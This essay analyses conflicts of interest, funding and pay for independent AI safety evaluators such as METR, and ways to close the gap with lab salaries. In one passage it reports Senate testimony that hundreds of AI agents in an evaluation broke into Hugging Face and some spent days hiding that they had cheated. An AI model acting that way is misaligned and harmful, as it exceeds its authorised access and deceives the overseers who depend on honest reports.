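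Scientific journals put a time limit on which past interests authors must declare. *PNAS* sets it at 48 months before submission, so someone who left OpenAI in November 2025 would have to declare the job until November 2029. The journal requires only disclosure, so authors with such ties can still publish. If METR instead barred people from assessing a former employer for four years, much of what they knew about the company would be out of date by the time they could use it.

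Bak-Coleman's second criticism is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop one lab from controlling an evaluator that assesses another. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. A minority investor may have no control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any. American heart associations use a stricter rule for the experts who write their treatment guidelines. Experts with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

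The third concerns relatives and friends. The standard covers shares owned by a spouse or dependent. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, takes funding from a charity run by the lab's investor and, during the evaluation, gets a job offer from the lab at four times his salary. No specific question on the checklist would require him to disclose any of this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably would, though an evaluator willing to hide shares with his sister might ignore it.

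He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 doesn't address a lab's power to refuse future access. The second problem could be more serious than the personal ties. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticizing Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the same project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. A questionnaire for evaluators can't fix this, because only the lab decides whom to let in.

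Bak-Coleman first wrote about the Forum in late November, and people involved in it replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He published his criticisms of the standard on 3 December, so the Forum's members have had little time to respond in detail. Part of an answer may be in their documents, which describe AEF-1 as a minimum that each evaluator's own policy is supposed to exceed. METR disclosed the job talks although the checklist didn't require it, and Transluce's rule covers spouses' interests. But if the standard relies on each evaluator to fill the gaps, a less careful one could meet the minimum and still call itself independent. Adding questions about recent employment and current job talks would take almost no effort.

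Evaluators also disagree about taking money from the labs they assess.

| Rule | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from labs for evaluations | Has taken no money from AI companies | Allows them with disclosure; had taken none by November 2026 | Generally asks for a market-rate fee |
| Other funding from labs or their staff | Refuses donations from frontier lab employees | Accepts donations from lab employees and publishes the share | Refuses grants and investments from labs it evaluates |
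| Free computing or model access | Accepts | Accepts and discloses | No rule in its published norms |
| Staff with a financial interest in the lab | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone with a significant interest | Recuses |

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn fair pay for their work, as in more established industries, and it won't accept fees that depend on the result. It still has an incentive to keep labs as repeat customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, doesn't rule out fees either, but it calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs. If a lab bought a significant amount of Apollo's monitoring software, Apollo would have trouble meeting that condition at that lab.

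### Safety staff inside the labs

Most of these ties look small compared with those of the lab employees who write the risk reports that METR reviews. If the median Anthropic employee does own about $10 million of the company's equity, a 1% fall in its share price would cost that person $100,000. The mean holding is much larger, and the same fall would reduce it by about $439,000. Safety staff may own more or less than their colleagues, but an evaluator's recusal rules would bar nearly all of them from assessing Anthropic.

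Owning shares gives employees a reason to prevent some disasters, since a catastrophe that destroyed the company would also destroy their savings. Their conflict of interest is greatest over delays. Postponing a model's release by three months costs shareholders money almost immediately, while the accident it might prevent is uncertain and could mainly hurt people outside the company.

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. One reply distinguished between giving no employees equity, paying only safety staff in cash at the same total value, and paying safety staff less. The last policy would push people who care about both safety and money towards jobs that make models more capable.

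Paying safety staff entirely in cash looks affordable. Giving 300 people at Anthropic $882,000 a year each in cash instead of shares would cost about $265 million, roughly what the company spent in a day and a half in the third quarter. Their incomes would no longer depend on the share price, though their managers would still set their pay and could fire them. Many might refuse the exchange, since people who took cash in early 2025 would have missed most of the rise in Anthropic's value.

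An outside evaluator who owns no shares in a lab is better placed than the lab's own staff to disagree with it in public, but the staff know more and can object before a decision is final. Evaluators who come from a lab bring some of that knowledge with them, so banning all former lab employees from evaluation work would do more harm than good.

### Political criticism and the defence

METR's ties became a political issue in September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. Critics also objected to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger.

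Curi's main example is that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. That answers the most serious version of the charge, but board appointments usually take a while to arrange, so it also matters when the foundation first approached him.

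*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps similar links across the Forum's members. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI has hosted both METR and Transluce. One reason to use several evaluators is that they might disagree, and shared advisers and donors make that somewhat less likely.

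Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with oil investors funding charities that fund environmental inspectors. Most people would be suspicious. He also compares METR's funding to that of a foundation for a smoke-free world funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris. That comparison is less fair to METR, because Philip Morris paid the foundation directly, while METR's donors are individuals and foundations, some of whom have invested in labs. His broader point about legitimacy stands even if every evaluator is honest, because the public has to trust these assessments without being able to check most of the evidence.

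The critics also worry that donors' shares in Anthropic would make METR too gentle with the company and, conversely, that effective altruism would make it too alarmed about AI. Bass tries to reconcile these worries by arguing that Anthropic's success enriches the donors behind both METR and the groups that spread fear of AI, and that this fear makes evaluators seem more necessary. METR's published work doesn't fully fit either criticism. Its conclusion about rogue deployments was partly alarming and partly reassuring, and METR publicly objected that Anthropic's redactions left readers too dependent on METR's judgement. An evaluator captured by Anthropic might have kept quiet about the redactions, though a few examples can't rule out subtler bias.

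AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by saying that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former lab staff are well suited to evaluating models. Some critics partly agree. In 2023, a commenter on an online forum wrote that METR wasn't really independent but that no other candidates were available.

Scarcity explains why evaluators have these ties, but the ties can still do harm. Looking outside the field may not help either. Curi mentions the defense contractor Booz Allen as an alternative, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, though they are direct competitors. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture, with which it also has a large commercial partnership.

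Even in a small field, evaluators could divide the work differently. Under the heart associations' approach, a former Anthropic researcher could explain how the company's monitoring works and suggest where to look, while colleagues with no shares, recent job or pending offer there decided what to conclude. With 27 technical staff, METR should have enough people to do this on most projects. In the November assessment, it instead let the person with the conflict do the work and asked a colleague to review it.

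## What could narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Raising every outside evaluator's pay to a lab's level would cost a few hundred million dollars a year. The labs could easily afford that, while donors would struggle to sustain it. But higher pay wouldn't quickly produce more experienced people, so it may do less for the money than bringing newcomers into the field or giving evaluators more authority.

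### What it would cost to match lab pay

Giving 200 evaluators a raise of $1 million a year each would cost $200 million a year. Someone on METR's general pay range would then earn $1.3 million to $1.5 million, about what the average Anthropic employee costs the company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the raises would equal about 0.3% of a year's revenue at that rate.

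Two hundred people is a large part of the field. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together have a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. If all 200 worked for US charities and their pay rose from $400,000 to $1.4 million, the federal tax on charity pay above $1 million would add another $17 million.

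The same sum is large for donors. METR's $71 million in recent commitments would cover the 200 raises for about four months. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a charitable fund that directed a little over $1 million to frontier AI projects in six months, enough for one evaluator's raise for a year.

### Why more money might only bid up pay

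Most of the $200 million could go to people who would have done the work anyway. If 150 of the 200 would have been evaluators without the raise, the money buys 50 extra people, at $4 million each per year. The same money could instead pay for about 330 new evaluators at $600,000 each, including overheads, if that many suitable people were available.

Labs would also respond to attempts to narrow the gap. Fortune (2025) reported insiders' estimates that the world had fewer than 1,000 top AI research scientists. Evaluators don't need most of those people, but a rich employer can bid up pay in any small pool of talent. After Meta's offers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI paid large retention bonuses, and pay rose much faster than anyone could train new researchers. To keep someone from joining METR, a lab could grant another $1 million of shares without spending any cash.

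Pay doesn't always decide where people work, even for top researchers. Fortune reported that several researchers had turned Meta down for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Higher pay does attract newcomers over several years, but a student who chooses evaluation in 2027 because of the salary may not be able to lead an assessment until 2030, and labs are releasing new models every few months.

### Donor-funded salaries

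Donations are the simplest way to fund higher pay, because a nonprofit's board can raise salaries without waiting for a new law. METR already uses donations to pay salaries close to the labs', but it does not offer equity.

A charity could imitate vesting without shares by promising each employee an extra $400,000 a year in cash, payable only to those who stay. For METR's staff of 40, that would cost $16 million a year on top of roughly $24 million for existing pay and overheads, so the $71 million would last less than two years instead of three. The charity would do better to pay in yearly instalments, because paying someone on $500,000 all $1.6 million in the fourth year would cost it $231,000 in tax on pay above $1 million.

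The payments would make it harder for labs to poach METR's staff, but they couldn't triple in value as shares can. Linking them to lab share prices would solve that, but it would recreate the conflict of interest that METR exists to avoid. Relying on donor money also puts METR at risk if a few large funders lose interest, and some of those funders have invested in the labs.

### Special public pay scales

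Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could pay them more than the government does, which they call critical when overseeing a lucrative industry. US law already lets federal bank regulators set their own pay scales.

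Government institutes could use the same approach, though their staff would still have no equity. Raising 100 people from the federal cap of $197,200 to the middle of METR's range would cost about $20 million a year, twice CAISI's entire allocation. Britain already tops up civil service pay with a technical allowance. Raising 100 people there from the middle of level 6 to the bottom of METR's range would cost about $11 million before pensions, or 12% of the institute's funding.

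Special pay scales are also easy for politicians to attack. Regulators cut the PCAOB chair's salary by roughly half for 2026, from about $670,000 a year. And good salaries did not stop accounting firms from hiring the board's inspectors. KPMG recruited some of them and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

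Governments can avoid their pay limits by contracting work out. Founders Pledge argues that the American, British and European bodies need outside expertise just to fulfil their basic mandates. It gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop evaluations of how well models manipulate people, and Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject. Both projects were for the EU AI Office. Donors therefore paid for part of a regulator's work, but this did not raise the pay of the regulator's own technical staff.

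### Painter's argument for clear rules

In the August interview that 金融界 summarized, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that more lab employees might join METR, even without equity, if a clear regulatory system existed. He expected the field to grow very quickly whether government wrote the rules or the industry agreed on common standards.

The argument is plausible because a legal mandate would make the job matter more. A lab can currently end an evaluator's access, but a required audit would go ahead even if the lab objected. Benton left Anthropic for METR hoping to change companies' incentives, and others with the same motive might follow if evaluators had more power. Steady demand for legally required audits would also make the job more secure.

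But new rules would increase the labs' demand for the same people. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. If each company hired ten people for its team, that would be 60 safety jobs, many of them paid partly in shares. American companies went through something similar after 2004, when a new law required them to have their internal financial controls audited and audit fees rose sharply.

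Painter's Senate testimony on 30 September gave reasons for outside scrutiny but little evidence about recruitment. He stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he described how OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and around 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Some agents then spent days trying to conceal that they had cheated.

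Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what frontier models can do. Disclosure could ease the staff shortage because academics can study published evidence without joining an evaluator. At the same hearing, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, which would probably bring his firm business.

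### What current laws and bills require

Few laws yet provide the clear rules that Painter describes. The six companies' pledges to the White House are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to independent external evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the AI Act. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that the commitment depends on whether signatories can find qualified assessors. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse companies from hiring them, and weak demand would then give fewer people a reason to train as evaluators.

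In the United States, the Massachusetts bill is more demanding. It would require yearly audits and regular risk evaluations, but it covers only one state. A federal bill under discussion in August would also have required third-party audits of large developers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged in September that Congress was unlikely to pass AI safety legislation before the November election. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants the government to require embedded independent reviewers right away, but describes Congress and the president as far from consensus.

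Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents, compel documents and testimony, and bring in groups such as METR. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face breach had done so with OpenAI's consent. The new body would need its own investigators, so it would face the same hiring problems as CAISI unless Congress exempted it from the federal pay cap.

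A mandate would also expose evaluators to legal costs. A lab could sue over a good-faith finding that lowered its share price, and even a successful defense might ruin a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a carefully limited legal safe harbor for auditors who follow good practice.

### Collecting money from the labs

Making labs pay for their own oversight seems fair and is cheap for them, but how the money reaches evaluators matters a lot. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to direct payment without recommending one.

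| Method | Effect on independence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab chooses and pays its auditor | The auditor has a reason to please the lab | The lab can shop for a lenient auditor |
| The lab pays, but a third party assigns the auditor | The lab can't reward leniency with repeat work | The lab may still dispute the fee or restrict access |
| All labs pay into a pool, and a third party assigns and pays auditors | No auditor depends on one lab's money | Industry or government could capture the body that runs the pool |
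| Insurers choose and pay | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a risk | Insurers may decline to cover the largest risks |

Direct payment is especially risky in a field with so few customers. Accountants treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. If an AI auditor earned all its fees in equal shares from the six companies in the White House accord, each would provide about 17%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though firms could also stay below the existing one by taking on other clients.

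Some experimental evidence supports pooling. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent others to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment method mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is scheming.

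A levy on labs' revenue would bring the pool little from a lab such as Safe Superintelligence, which has put research ahead of selling products, so a levy on computing spending might be fairer. The pool could pay evaluators well, but it couldn't force labs to give them access. Without a legal right of access, evaluators would still have to worry about whether labs would invite them back.

Insurers have a strong interest in accurate audits because they pay when something goes wrong. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that insurers are better suited to pricing the everyday risks of using AI than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Some insurers are already trying to exclude AI from their policies.

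### Fixed-term secondments

A lab could lend researchers to an evaluator or a government institute for a year or two. The researchers would keep their salaries and their shares would continue to vest, which would close almost all of the pay gap for them. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, lending ten people for a year would cost the lab about $14 million and the evaluator very little.

These people would still own shares in the lab and expect to return to it, so they couldn't credibly assess their own employer, and a rival would be reluctant to show them its secrets. They could still build testing tools or train junior evaluators. A lab could also offer unpaid leave that paused vesting rather than cancelling unvested shares. This would cost the lab less and let people try the work without giving up millions.

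Brundage and colleagues suggest a more limited role for recent lab employees, as subcontractors on one technical part of an audit that someone else leads. They recognize that the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors take responsibility for their findings by signing them.

The closest arrangement today runs in the opposite direction, with METR's team working inside Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace. METR's staff may come to identify with the people around them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Fixed terms would reduce this risk, but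 each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

### How conflict rules raise the price of joining

Rules that protect independence often make evaluation jobs more expensive to take. Like Anthropic, Brundage and colleagues don't want lead auditors to hold equity in the company they audit. A former lab employee with $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing would owe up to about $2.4 million in federal tax if they sold, and would miss any later rise in the share price. Barnes has said she sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work, and so missed the large gains since.

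Federal employees who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can often defer the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Congress could extend that relief to accredited evaluators. This would delay some tax revenue but make strict rules much cheaper for rich former lab staff to accept. The change wouldn't help people whose shares are still locked up or unvested.

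Waiting periods mostly affect people who want to join a lab later. Suppose evaluators had to wait a year before working for any lab they had assessed. An evaluator with a lab offer worth $750,000 a year who spent that year in a $350,000 programming job would lose $400,000. A new recruit who expects to work as an evaluator for two years, with an even chance of then moving to a lab, would face an expected loss of $100,000 per year of evaluation work. METR's risk report in early 2026 covered four companies, so the rule would have barred its contributors from much of the industry at once.

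An evaluator could pay people during the wait. If three METR employees on salaries of $500,000 left for labs each year, paying them would cost $1.5 million, about 6% of what METR probably spends on staff. It would also make leaving more comfortable, which METR might not want.

Stricter rules on personal relationships could further shrink the pool of evaluators. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under the standards for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That rule is reasonable in a profession with hundreds of thousands of members, but in a field of a few hundred it could exclude many of the people who know the systems best. It makes more sense to apply it only to whoever leads an assessment.

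### Enough good people

Evaluators can do their job without matching the labs' pay. Bank examiners and tax inspectors usually earn less than the people whose work they check. Evaluators need enough competent staff to cover the work, including a few who can spot what everyone else has missed.

By the estimate given earlier, about 120 people could evaluate five developers three times a year for four kinds of risk. At $600,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $72 million a year. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and roughly as much as METR raised in commitments over six months. Unlike the $200 million in the first example, the $72 million would pay for additional work.

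Chiodo would probably consider 120 too few. He argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. If he is right, evaluators need a wider range of specialists, but they could share some of them, such as a chip expert, or hire them for a single project.

Brundage and colleagues see universities as a promising source of new auditors. Many graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the extra income. Accreditation could begin with basic competence and then add specialties such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under supervision. A postdoc earning around $50,000 a year would find even half of METR's minimum salary attractive. But the labs could still outbid evaluators once these people had some experience, so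 universities might end up training staff for the labs instead.

More staff would not make every kind of audit possible. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They think evaluators could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but that the two highest are not yet technically feasible. They also warn that demanding more audits than the field has the capacity to deliver encourages auditors to cut corners, so they recommend measuring that capacity regularly before governments set requirements.

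Very high pay makes the most sense for a few senior evaluators. Giving 20 of them an extra $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, a tenth as much as giving it to all 200. The raises could also keep experienced evaluators in the field long enough to train others.
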